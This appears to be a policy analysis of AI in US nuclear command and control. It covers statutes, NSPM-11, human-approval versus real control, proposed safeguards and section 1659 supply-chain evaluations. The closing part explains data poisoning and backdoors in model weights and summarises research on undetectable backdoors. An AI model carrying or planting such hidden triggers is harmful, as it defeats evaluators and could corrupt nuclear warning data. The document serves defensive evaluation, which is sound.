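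"The functionality of weapons systems" would include the weapons' locks, arming mechanisms and guidance. AI could weaken these protections without controlling a weapon, for example if a maintenance program reported a faulty lock as sound. The phrase does not obviously cover satellites, radars or the software that combines their data, which are not weapons.

"The validation of communications from command authorities" concerns whether an order is genuine. The phrase covers orders sent down the chain of command, but not warnings sent up it. Missile crews now check that authentication codes match exactly. A model that estimated whether a garbled message was probably real would replace that check with a guess. Validation would matter even more after an attack on Washington, when the forces might have to recognize an order from a successor they had never heard from. An enemy could also use AI to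 imitate a president's voice. A statement of US policy cannot prevent this, but the risk is a good reason to keep relying on codes instead of voices.

The last phrase protects the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". An action is positive if someone has to do it before the process can continue, such as turning a launch key. A system that would launch in 60 seconds unless an officer canceled it would conflict with this principle, even if an officer watched the countdown. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed AI system would also conflict with it if no person had to act after the system selected a response.

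The statute's third phrase refers only to "execution", whereas the Posture Review referred to "informing and executing". An AI system could therefore write the entire warning assessment without violating that phrase, as long as people still carried out the president's order. The statute is harder to replace than the Posture Review but covers less of the decision process.

Section 1638(b) is also weak as law. It uses the word "should", names no official, sets no deadline, requires no report and attaches no penalty. Congress has written much firmer rules for the same systems. Under section 1656 of the Fiscal Year 2018 act, the secretary of defense "may not procure" certain Chinese and Russian telecommunications equipment for nuclear missions. That section also sets a starting date and limits who can grant waivers. A court could apply section 1656 by comparing a contract with the rule, but to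 apply section 1638(b) it would first have to decide whether a statement of policy creates any duty, and courts are usually reluctant to find one.

The sentence still has some use. A president cannot revoke it with a memorandum, and members of Congress can quote it when questioning officials and refuse to fund a program that contradicts it.

### What NSPM-11 removed

Biden's framework had no such protection. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was the main guidance issued under NSM-25, so the new memorandum also ended its explicit ban on using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".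 *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticized the new memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as lip service.

NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Repealing the ban did not authorize AI to launch them, and the codes, keys and crew votes needed to carry out a launch order do not depend on NSM-25. The best public evidence that the policy has survived is the administration's report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference earlier in 2026, which said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Section 1638(b) remains law. NSPM-11 does not withdraw the statement Biden made with Xi or mention the 2022 Posture Review, though the review described the policy of a president who has left office.

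Before the instruction disappeared, a lawyer or inspector reviewing a new system could have checked it against the framework's list of prohibited uses and stopped it. A sentence in a diplomatic report gives that person a much weaker basis for doing so.

The general language of NSPM-11 fills only part of the gap. AI systems must respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of "individuals", implying that people hold authority. Systems must also be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is sensible for most software but too weak for a nuclear launch. Nobody can recall the missiles, so protection has to come from a person's approval beforehand.

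More specific rules may exist in secret. The memorandum ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. Either could restore the nuclear ban word for word. A classified ban would bind American officers as much as a public one, but it could not reassure Russia or China.

There is no longer a public rule on "informing", and the command that runs the nuclear forces is using more AI. Its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams", according to Kimball's speech for the Arms Control Association. The statement does not establish that AI is part of nuclear warning, because the command also analyzes much other data.

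### The unfinished revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also ordered the Department of Defense to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version. If it has not, the January 2023 version still applies.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as summarized in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, sets testing requirements and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive contains no separate rule for nuclear launch. It was written for weapon systems, so it probably would not cover a program that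 summarized warning data for the president.

A revision might extend the directive's reviews to software for nuclear planning if it adopted the definition in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A revision could also weaken the existing rules. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

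### The defense acts and pending bills

Congress has considered replacing its statement of policy with a prohibition, but the Fiscal Year 2026 defense act did little to advance one. LawAI, a legal research organization, highlights five of the act's AI provisions, including a new steering committee, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five bans AI in nuclear launch decisions.

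The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the Fiscal Year 2027 act would have gone much further. Liang reports that it categorically banned the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's wider rules for military AI would require systems to give operators enough data to monitor them, allow operators to intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems worked, although the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

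The ban covered the launch decision but not targeting. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have barred AI from targeting. Neither measure would prevent a president from basing a launch decision on an AI assessment. The House Armed Services Committee's version was less detailed. Committee documents list a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and Liang describes it as more deferential to the Pentagon.

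On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still had to pass both chambers. The Senate committee's ban will bind the department only if the president signs an act that includes it.

### Approval without control

Even a binding rule that a human must approve nuclear use would not guarantee human control. A human is in the loop if an action cannot happen until a person actively approves it. Human control also requires that the person has enough time and information to judge the action and is free in practice to refuse it.

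Suppose a president sees only an AI summary, which reports 200 incoming missiles with high confidence and recommends a response. The president asks the advisers on the call for their views, but they have read the same summary, so nobody on the call can discover an error in it. The president then orders a strike. This satisfies the Biden-Xi statement, because a human decided, and it satisfies section 1638(b) if crews then turn their keys. It might even satisfy the promise about "informing" if an officer pressed a button to forward the summary.

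Presidents have always relied on summaries, and human briefers can also leave things out. But a briefer can answer questions about where a claim came from, and other officers who have seen the sensor data can interrupt. A summary becomes dangerous when it replaces every other source. The president in the example would have had much better control if one adviser had been looking at the radar data directly.

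Suppose an officer has two minutes to confirm a warning. Opening the raw satellite data takes 40 seconds, reaching the radar site takes 60 and comparing the two takes 45. The full check takes 145 seconds, so the officer must skip part of it or miss the deadline. If the system treats silence at the deadline as consent, no human is in the loop. Treating silence as refusal keeps the human in the loop, but an officer who fears blocking a real warning then has a strong reason to press "confirm" without finishing the check.

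Two minutes can be enough. In November 1979, officers with direct sensor data noticed in less than a minute that something was wrong. The useful measure is therefore the time left after the necessary checks. A rule that requires only human confirmation does not ensure that there is any time left.

The hardest failure to notice comes from a model that filters out contrary evidence. Suppose an officer has plenty of time and full authority to reject a warning. Before looking at the data, the officer puts the odds that the alarm is real at 1 to 100. The satellite then reports a launch, which is 100 times more likely to happen in a real attack than in a false alarm. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance of attack.

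Suppose a radar that should have seen the missiles detects nothing, and that this is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. The odds of an attack fall from even to 1 to 50, or about a 2 percent chance. If the model discards the missing detection as uninformative, the officer never makes this adjustment. Even with perfect reasoning, the officer would believe an attack is 25 times more likely than the full evidence suggests. Extra time would not help, because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. Training against automation bias would not help much either, because the officer never sees the contrary evidence.

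### Turning approval into control

These failures need different fixes, and a single promise to keep a human in the loop addresses none of them. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of Arms Control Today, argues that "cooperative security agreements must turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards". The companion feature, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, covers the wider use of AI across nuclear forces. International agreements would help, but a government can adopt most of the practical measures alone.

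#### Independent evidence channels

An independent channel carries sensor data to officers without passing it through the model. This directly addresses the problems with filtered evidence and the president's summary. Officers used such channels to reject the false warnings in 1979 and 1980. The channel has to be independent all the way to the screen, because a separate cable adds very little if the same model chooses which radar readings to highlight.

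More data can also distract people, so the display should put the model's answer next to the few readings most likely to contradict it. For a missile warning, these might be the number of sensors that should have detected the missiles and the number that did. An adviser could read out both numbers in seconds.

#### Minimum decision time

A rule could guarantee the president, or an officer confirming a warning, a minimum time to decide. In Blair's timetable, the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Guaranteeing the president ten minutes instead of seven would delay the launch of US land-based missiles to between minutes 25 and 30, so some might still be in their silos when the warheads arrived. Against a submarine missile that lands in 15 minutes, the same guarantee would make launch under attack nearly impossible.

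A government that adopts a strict minimum decision time therefore also gives up prompt retaliation in some cases. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation anyway. Governments that want to keep the option could adopt a weaker rule that gives any processing time AI saves to the people deciding. If software cut two minutes from the warning stage, the president would get nine minutes instead of seven, and commanders could not use the saving to bring the deadline forward.

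#### Logging

A log should record what data the model received, what it discarded, what it displayed, and when a person approved the result. A record of only the final screen would miss a radar reading the model had discarded. Investigators can use logs to learn from false alarms and exercises, though logs are no use to a president during the half hour of an attack.

Exercises could also measure control directly. Suppose officers handle 500 simulated warnings, and the model assesses 50 of them wrongly. If the officers approve every assessment, they will be right 90 percent of the time without catching a single error. The share of the 50 wrong assessments that they reject is a much better measure of control. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence. By the statistical rule of three, catching all 50 supports only the claim that officers miss fewer than about 6 percent of such errors,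 and officers who know they are in an exercise may be more suspicious than usual.

#### Firebreaks

In his speech, Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" that block any move toward nuclear use without human approval. For example, warning software would have no physical connection to launch systems. Engineers could inspect this separation, and it would be a strong barrier against software triggering a launch by itself. It would not stop a president who decided to launch because of that software's warnings, since people would relay the order. Kimball would also keep AI out of selecting nuclear targets and changing them during a war.

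#### Fail-safe reviews

Someone still has to check whether these measures work together. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for a new kind of review that deals with AI. She argues that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also says that people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

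A useful review would first map every place where AI affects what a decision-maker sees, including intelligence and cyber defense systems outside nuclear command. Reviewers could then remove or corrupt one model at a time during an exercise and see whether officers noticed. This would have a good chance of exposing the president's dependence on one summary, which an inspection of the launch equipment alone would miss.

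A review every few years suits hardware that changes slowly, but it is too infrequent for AI models, which a supplier may update several times a year. Certain changes, such as retraining a model that handles warning data, would need to automatically reopen the relevant part of the review. Reviewers also need independence from the command that runs the system and authority to delay its use, since otherwise their findings are only advice. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that military officials should have to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors should check their practices.

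### Secrecy, verification and lost speed

Officials have good reason to keep much of this secret. An enemy could use a public description of which sensor lines bypass the model to choose which lines to jam or falsify, and a detailed log would be valuable to a foreign spy. The UN resolution allows for this by calling on governments to share information voluntarily and without harming national security. A government could give full findings to reviewers and legislators with security clearances, and publish only that a review took place, how many serious faults it found and how many remain. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewers, but they would know more than they do from the promises alone.

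Verification between rivals is harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to tell whether an officer weighs a warning or approves everything. Even an inspector in the room could be misled, because engineers could change the software after the visit. A treaty on human control would therefore give weaker assurance than one limiting missiles.

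However, many of the safeguards are worth having even without verification. An American officer who can see the raw radar data is less likely to help start a war by mistake, whatever Russia does with its own displays. Verification matters much more for measures that would leave one side at a disadvantage if the other cheated, such as giving up prompt retaliation.

Independent checks slow decisions, so they should be used where a mistake would matter most. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI could benefit weapon safety and security, planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people keep judgment over critical decisions. A program that predicts when a cooling pump will fail doesn't need a separate channel for sending evidence to the president. For a warning that might lead to a launch, a 30-second check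 against an independent sensor would take about 7 percent of a seven-minute decision.

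## What section 1659 requires

Checking an AI model's answer against an independent sensor protects an officer only if the sensor is sound. If someone has tampered with a chip in a radar, the check could confirm a false warning or hide a real attack. Congress ordered the secretary of defense to look for weaknesses of this kind in nuclear command and related systems in section 1659 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24—Nuclear Posture* reprints the section in full. The section's deadlines count from December 12, 2017, the day the act became law.

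### Which programs it covers

A "covered program" is one that relates to nuclear weapons, NC3, continuity of government or ballistic missile defense, though the section's title mentions only NC3 and continuity of government.

A program can belong to more than one of these groups. The satellites of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), for example, serve both missile warning and missile defense. The overlap matters because one duty in the section applies only to NC3 and continuity of government.

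The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a small software project as well as a fleet of satellites. Section 1659 assigns all the duties to the secretary of defense, but the Department of Energy builds the warheads. The section therefore applies more clearly to missiles and submarines than to the warheads they carry.

### The plan and the evaluations

The secretary first had to write a plan for the evaluations, including the people and resources they would need. The plan was due within 180 days, by June 10, 2018. It went to the congressional defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

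The secretary then had until December 31, 2019, to evaluate "the supply chain vulnerabilities of each covered program". The text does not specify what an evaluation must involve. Either sending the main contractor a questionnaire or taking chips apart in a laboratory might satisfy the wording. The two methods would produce very different findings, because a contractor may not know who made the parts inside an assembly it bought.

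Section 1659 required the plan, any waivers and the new threat-assessment requirements to go to congressional committees, but it did not require the evaluations' findings to be sent. An official who finished every evaluation on time and did not report the results would not have broken this law. The committees could still demand the findings, and may have received classified briefings.

### The waiver

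The secretary could excuse a program, or a single weapon system within one, from the evaluation or from its deadline. To do so, the secretary had to certify to the defense committees before the end of 2019 that "all known supply chain vulnerabilities" had "minimal consequences" for the system's ability to meet its requirements. The secretary had to make these decisions case by case.

Because this test covers only "known" vulnerabilities, a system could pass without being fully examined. Suppose engineers have examined 20 of a system's 40 critical parts and found two minor problems. The secretary could certify the system because every known vulnerability is minor, even though nobody has examined the other 20 parts. A system that nobody had examined at all could pass most easily, since it would have no known vulnerabilities. Congress could have closed this gap by requiring a minimum search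 for vulnerabilities before certification.

A program with a serious known weakness could not get a waiver or even a short extension, which makes sense because such a program most needed the evaluation. But the section sets no new date for an evaluation that the secretary postponed, so an extension could last indefinitely.

### Mitigation for two kinds of program

When an evaluation finds a vulnerability, the secretary must develop "strategies for mitigating the risks" only if the program relates to NC3 or continuity of government. For nuclear weapons and missile defense, the section requires an evaluation but no mitigation strategy.

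The limit is easy to miss because the law identifies the two groups only by the letters of their subparagraphs. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2810—FY18 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2017), which contains an early draft, omits it. So does the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY18 NDAA Joint Explanatory Statement*, which describes the final compromise between the chambers. Neither explains the limit. Congress may have believed other rules already protected weapons and missile defense well enough, but that is a guess.

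Suppose evaluators discover that an untrustworthy company makes chips for both a missile's guidance system and a terminal that receives launch orders. Section 1659 requires the secretary to develop a strategy only for the terminal, though other rules may require action on the guidance chip. A good strategy for the terminal would meet the requirement even if it were never funded.

### Top priority and threat assessments

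The second half of the section concerns supply chain risk management, the department's routine work of finding and reducing such risks. By June 10, 2018, the secretary had to issue or update a Department of Defense Instruction, a type of internal rule, to give covered programs "the highest priority" in this work. The priority applies to both buying new systems and maintaining old ones.

The secretary also had to set requirements for collecting and analyzing information about supply-chain threats to these programs. The requirements were due to the congressional intelligence committees as well as the defense committees within 120 days, by April 11, 2018.

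The department already had a procedure for this in Instruction 5200.44, which dates from 2012. The DoD Inspector General's *Air Force Space Command Supply Chain Risk Management of Strategic Capabilities* (2018) describes it in detail. In outline, a program office takes these steps:

1. It lists the system's missions and the functions that each mission needs.
2. It traces every function to the hardware, software and firmware (software built into a device) that performs or protects it.
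3. It rates each component from level I, where a failure would end the whole mission, to level IV, where the effect would be negligible.
4. It asks intelligence analysts to assess the suppliers of the level I and II components.
5. It uses their answers to choose protections, such as buying from a safer supplier.

The fourth step works only if the office knows who made the part. A programmable chip in a radar may come from a fourth-tier supplier, a company several contracts removed from the one the government pays.

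Section 1659 puts covered programs ahead of other military purchases but does not rank them against one another, so it does not determine whether a warning satellite or a missile interceptor should come first. If analysts could assess 200 suppliers a year and the covered programs submitted 1,000, assessing them all would take five years.

### What the text leaves out

The section does not mention AI. It does not mention software or chips either, so the omission does not exclude AI from an evaluation.

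Section 1659 also does not define "supply chain vulnerability". Instruction 5200.44 defines the related term "supply chain risk" as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, secretly add an unwanted function or otherwise compromise it. A law for the Department of Energy, quoted in GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain*, has nearly the same definition and also limits the term to acts by an adversary.

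People also use the term for ordinary problems with supply. *An Examination of the US NC3 Industrial and Innovation Base* (Gardner 2019) describes a National Defense University course on whether industry is ready to support NC3 modernization. The course covers supply-chain risks that could keep the department from buying technology on time and at a reasonable price. If the only maker of a satellite part went bankrupt, that would be a serious vulnerability in this sense but would not count as one under the Instruction. Section 1659 leaves the department to choose between the two meanings, and the choice could greatly change what an evaluation finds.

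The law requires only one round of evaluations. But suppliers change owners, move factories and update software, so a good evaluation from 2019 becomes less useful every year. It also doesn't cover components that a program added later, including AI models. It is unclear whether a program that began in 2024 needs an evaluation, since the only deadline had already passed. The priority rules have no end date, so they are the part of section 1659 most likely to affect new programs.

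The section does not require the department to publish anything. It also does not ban any supplier or require the secretary to stop buying from a company that the evaluators consider dangerous. The powers to exclude a supplier are in other laws.

### Section 1656 and the yearly cyber assessment

Section 1656 of the same act bans certain suppliers. Section 1651 created a recurring review, which is now section 499 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code.

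| | Section 1656 | Section 1659 | 10 U.S.C. 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Stop buying certain telecommunications equipment and services tied to China or Russia | Evaluate supply-chain vulnerabilities | Assess whether nuclear command could keep working through a cyberattack |
| Who must act | Secretary of defense | Secretary of defense | Heads of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command |
| Timing | Ban from December 12, 2018 | Evaluations once, by December 31, 2019 | At least once a year until the end of 2032 |
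| What Congress receives | A statement of whether the department uses such equipment, and any waivers | The plan, any waivers and the threat-assessment requirements | The assessment, and briefings every quarter |

Section 1656 bans telecommunications equipment and services from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, and from any entity that the secretary reasonably believes is owned or controlled by, or otherwise connected to, the Chinese or Russian government. The ban applies when the equipment is a substantial or essential part of a system used for nuclear deterrence or homeland defense, or a critical technology within one.

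Its waiver is much harder to get than the one in section 1659, and it lasts only one year. To grant it, the secretary must find that the waiver serves national security, certify that other protections "guarantee" the mission, and already be removing the equipment from that mission. Only the deputy secretary or the heads of the council that oversees NC3 may grant it in the secretary's place. Section 1659 does not limit who may sign a waiver.

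The House draft explained the ban by quoting congressional testimony. Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2015 that using Huawei equipment was "a risk we felt was unacceptable". At the same hearing, the deputy secretary of defense said he did not believe the Pentagon operated any Huawei systems. The final act dropped these quotations but kept the ban. If the deputy secretary was right, the ban may have changed the department's purchases little, though it made the policy harder to reverse.

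A ban on named companies is fairly easy to enforce, but it works best against suppliers the government already suspects. Section 1656 also covers only telecommunications, so it would not obviously apply to a guidance chip. An evaluation under section 1659 could find a dangerous supplier that nobody had thought to name, if the evaluators traced the parts far enough back.

Under section 499, the two commanders must consider attacks by Russia, China and any other likely enemy, and state how confident each is that the nuclear deterrent could carry out its mission against a top-tier cyber threat. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires the report to go through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the NC3 oversight council to the secretary, who must send it to Congress within 90 days of its submission. The quarterly briefings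 must cover break-ins at contractors that may have exposed NC3 designs, which is the review's clearest link to supply chains.

Regular reports give Congress a chance to respond. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that one of these classified assessments had raised concern in Congress. The defense bill that both chambers passed that week required the department to plan how to defend NC3 from cyberattack and to set up oversight of that work. Section 1659 requires no comparable report that could prompt Congress to revisit the issue.

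Two neighboring sections deal with intelligence and secrecy. Section 1655 set up a center to bring together the protection of NC3 and continuity-of-government programs, and required yearly reports to Congress through 2021. Section 1658 required guides for officials on which information about NC3, continuity of government and nuclear deterrence to keep from the public. Guides for existing programs were due by March 19, 2019, nine months before the supply-chain evaluations. Outside the nuclear provisions, section 807, reprinted in Wifcon's *Process for Enhanced Supply Chain Scrutiny*, required the department to take more account of supply-chain risk in its purchasing generally.

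### Why Congress acted

Neither the House committee's summary nor the final explanatory statement gives a reason for section 1659. It was most likely a response to complaints that the House Armed Services Committee had made a year earlier. The DoD Inspector General (2020) reprints those complaints in an audit of the Trident missile.

In February 2016 GAO reported that the Department of Defense was not making sure its agencies reported suspected counterfeit parts. That May the committee wrote that the department appeared to have "very little real data" about the supply chains of some critical systems. The department relied on assurances from its main contractors, who often relied on their subcontractors. The committee also doubted that searching intelligence databases would reveal what hardware and software the systems contained.

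The committee told the inspector general to audit systems run by the Missile Defense Agency and Air Force Space Command, the nuclear command system, and a delivery system for nuclear weapons. It wanted answers to three questions about each:

- Did the responsible agency examine the parts itself, or take its suppliers' word?
- Could it name the developers of critical software, firmware and chip designs, and give their nationalities?
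- How carefully had it checked second- and third-tier suppliers?

The same committee then wrote section 1659. The audits it had ordered covered three of the section's four subjects. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee published the provision without a number on June 22, 2017. It became section 1657 in the full committee's draft, 1667 in the House bill and 1659 in the final act, so it is easy to confuse with other sections. The Senate bill had no similar provision, but the Senate accepted the House text with one change, a requirement that the plan include personnel and resources.

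### What the auditors found

The inspector general published four audits between April 2017 and September 2020. The first covered Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, the interceptors meant to stop long-range missiles headed for the United States. The Missile Defense Agency did not keep an accurate list of the system's critical components, had not identified all their suppliers, and did not test the components rigorously for vulnerabilities.

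The audit of SBIRS, published in August 2018, shows most clearly what an evaluator would have faced. The auditors looked at two satellites under contract and an upgrade to the ground equipment. The program office's list of critical components named whole assemblies but not the chips inside them. When the auditors picked one assembly and asked what it contained, officials did not know and said they would have to ask the main contractor. That would take time and might cost extra, because the contract did not require the contractor to provide the information.

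The list also left out 58 custom-designed chips, although an annex to the production contract gave each chip's part number and supplier. The list included no critical software or firmware. The auditors asked the office the committee's question about the developers' names and nationalities, but the office could not answer it.

These gaps weakened the threat assessments. In the auditors' example, the office gave intelligence analysts the main contractor's name and address instead of the chipmakers'. It also marked every component as high priority, including ordinary network switches and firewalls. The analysts never responded to the requests about SBIRS hardware. They did assess the suppliers for another program, which makes communications terminals that can survive a nuclear explosion, after its staff sent the necessary details. This suggests that incomplete requests were at least part of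 the problem.

The inspector general concluded that an adversary had an "opportunity to infiltrate" the supply chain. The finding concerned weak defenses and did not show that anyone had tampered with a satellite. A more limited review of three other systems raised similar concerns. The Air Force agreed with all the recommendations and promised a full list of critical parts. The section 1659 deadline was sixteen months away, and evaluators would first have had to identify what was in the satellites.

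The third audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Supply Chain Risk Management Program for Nuclear Command, Control* (2020), is the most relevant to nuclear command, but its web page says only that the report is classified. Inside Defense reported that the audit was meant to determine whether the department had reduced the risk that an adversary could infiltrate the supply chain and sabotage the system. The inspector general announced the audit on June 11, 2018, one day after the section 1659 plan was due, and finished it in March 2020.

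The last audit examined the Trident II missile carried by US submarines. Censors removed nearly all of its findings about the Navy, along with the answers to the committee's three questions. The public version still shows that the Navy had not satisfied the auditors on two of their six recommendations and that the other four remained open.

The auditors also found that Instruction 5200.44 did not require a program to analyze its critical components or manage their risks if the program was already in its maintenance phase when the Instruction appeared in 2012. Submarines have carried the Trident II since 1990. The Navy designed it to last 25 years but now expects to use it until about 2040, so it will need replacement parts until then.

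Section 1659 does not fill this gap because the Trident II relates to nuclear weapons, one of the two groups for which the section requires no mitigation strategy. An evaluator could therefore have found a dangerous supplier for the missile's guidance system, and neither section 1659 nor the Instruction would clearly have required anyone to reduce the risk, though other rules may have. Pentagon officials agreed to clarify the duties for older systems in a separate instruction by the end of 2020.

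GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2016) found that the secretary of energy had never used a special purchasing authority meant to address supply-chain risks, and that the Department of Energy had no process for using it. The authority lapsed in June 2018, but Congress amended the provision that August.

### Whether the department complied

The four audits don't establish whether the secretary of defense carried out section 1659. The inspector general conducted them in response to the committee's 2016 request, and they covered only a few systems, whereas the section required an evaluation of every covered program that didn't have a waiver. Little public information is available about each of the section's duties.

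| Duty | Due | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-assessment requirements sent to Congress | April 11, 2018 | No copy or confirmation |
| Evaluation plan sent to Congress | June 10, 2018 | No copy or confirmation |
| New or updated Instruction | June 10, 2018 | A change to Instruction 5200.44 on October 15, 2018, with no established link to section 1659 |
| Waivers | Before December 31, 2019 | No number or list |
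| Evaluations | December 31, 2019 | No results or confirmation |
| Mitigation strategies for NC3 and continuity of government | No separate date | No copy or confirmation |

If the October 2018 change was the department's response to section 1659, it came four months late. The inspector general's reports date the change but do not connect it to the section, and the department could also have set the priority in a different instruction. Whatever the change contained, the gap for older systems remained when the auditors reported in September 2020.

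In June 2019, with the evaluations due in six months, the House committee called for plans to make NC3 more resilient, including protection of its supply chain, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC Adds NC3 Funds; Wants Talks With Russia, China* (2019). The committee may have been unhappy with the department's progress or may have wanted a broader plan. The August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code records no amendment to section 1659, so by then Congress had not added a second round of evaluations or a duty to report the results.

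The lack of public records is weak evidence that the department ignored the law, because it would have had good reason to classify every document in the table. But the department could publish the date it finished the evaluations and the number of waivers it granted without identifying any part or supplier.

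## How an AI component would fare in a section 1659 evaluation

Section 1659 applies to whole programs, so it covers an AI model inside one even though the text never mentions AI. Suppose the secretary of defense ordered a second round of evaluations, and two programs had added AI since the 2019 deadline. One uses a model to combine missile-warning data from satellites and radars. The other is a continuity-of-government tool that sorts messages after an attack and helps staff confirm who is speaking. Both programs are hypothetical, but the first resembles the Defense Innovation Unit's plan to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data.

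### What belongs to a model's supply chain

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security standards for the government's most sensitive systems, issued guidance on AI supply chain risks in March 2026. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the NSA counts training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services as parts of that supply chain. An evaluator could break these down further.

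| Layer | What it is | Possible weakness | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train or run the model | A counterfeit or altered part | The maker, and samples in a laboratory |
| Cloud hosting | The data center and network that run the model | The provider or an intruder cuts off the service | Contracts, access records, a test with the link cut |
| Open-source code | Free software that loads and runs the model | Malicious code in a downloaded package | The code itself, with malware scans |
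| Training data | The text, images or sensor recordings a model learns from | Corrupted examples | The origin of each dataset, and random samples |
| Labels | Tags that give the correct answer for each example | Wrong tags, by mistake or on purpose | A second person's labels for the same examples |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces | Hidden behavior | Whether the file is the approved one, and how the model behaves in tests |
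| Fine-tuning | Further training for a particular job | Hidden behavior added to a clean model | Who did the training, with what data |
| Updates | A new version of any layer | A change that nobody evaluated | Version records, and tests before and after |

Section 1513 of the Fiscal Year 2026 defense act, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), adds the software used to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. Including it is sensible. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attacker who can't change a language model and tampers only with a tool researchers use to examine the model's internal activity. An evaluator who downloads such a tool adds another supplier to the supply chain.

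In 2018 the Air Force's satellite program office could not identify the chips in its own assemblies. The people who label data for an AI component may be even harder to trace, because a contractor can hire a labeling company that pays people by the task.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than parts

Engineers can check a chip against its design and read a program's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains why such checks are not enough for AI. Malicious code hidden in a model's files is a familiar problem, and malware scanners can look for it. But an attacker can also use training to put a hidden behavior, such as ignoring a certain radar, into the model's weights. The weights are large tables of numbers, and reading them would not reveal the behavior.

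The two main dangers are data poisoning and backdoors. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model later misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a pattern in sensor data. Poisoning can create a backdoor, but someone who controls the training can also create one directly.

In some cases, even a perfect examination of a network's weights would not reveal a backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved this for a class of networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to compress the input into fewer numbers. A dishonest trainer can choose those weights so that they look random but contain a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost identical.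 Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find such pairs in a practical amount of time.

The statistical difference between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), leaving out smaller factors. If n were a million and m were 100, this limit would be 1 percent. An evaluator given one network, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could then correctly tell which it was at most 50.5 percent of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

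The theorem does not apply to ordinary language models, which are built differently. To use the key, the trainer would also need to control the model's input, which for a warning system means controlling what the sensors report. But the theorem shows that having all the files does not, in general, guarantee that experts can find a backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more reassuring result about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data. If an attacker can teach a model a secret trigger rule with a certain number of labeled examples, a defender with the same number can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) agreed with the proof.

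But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which typically come from deliberately trying to break the model or from investigating a failure. An evaluator examining a nuclear warning model before a first attack might have none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulate the random choices made during training. Evaluators therefore need to know who ran the training as well as where the data came from.

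### How little poisoned data is enough

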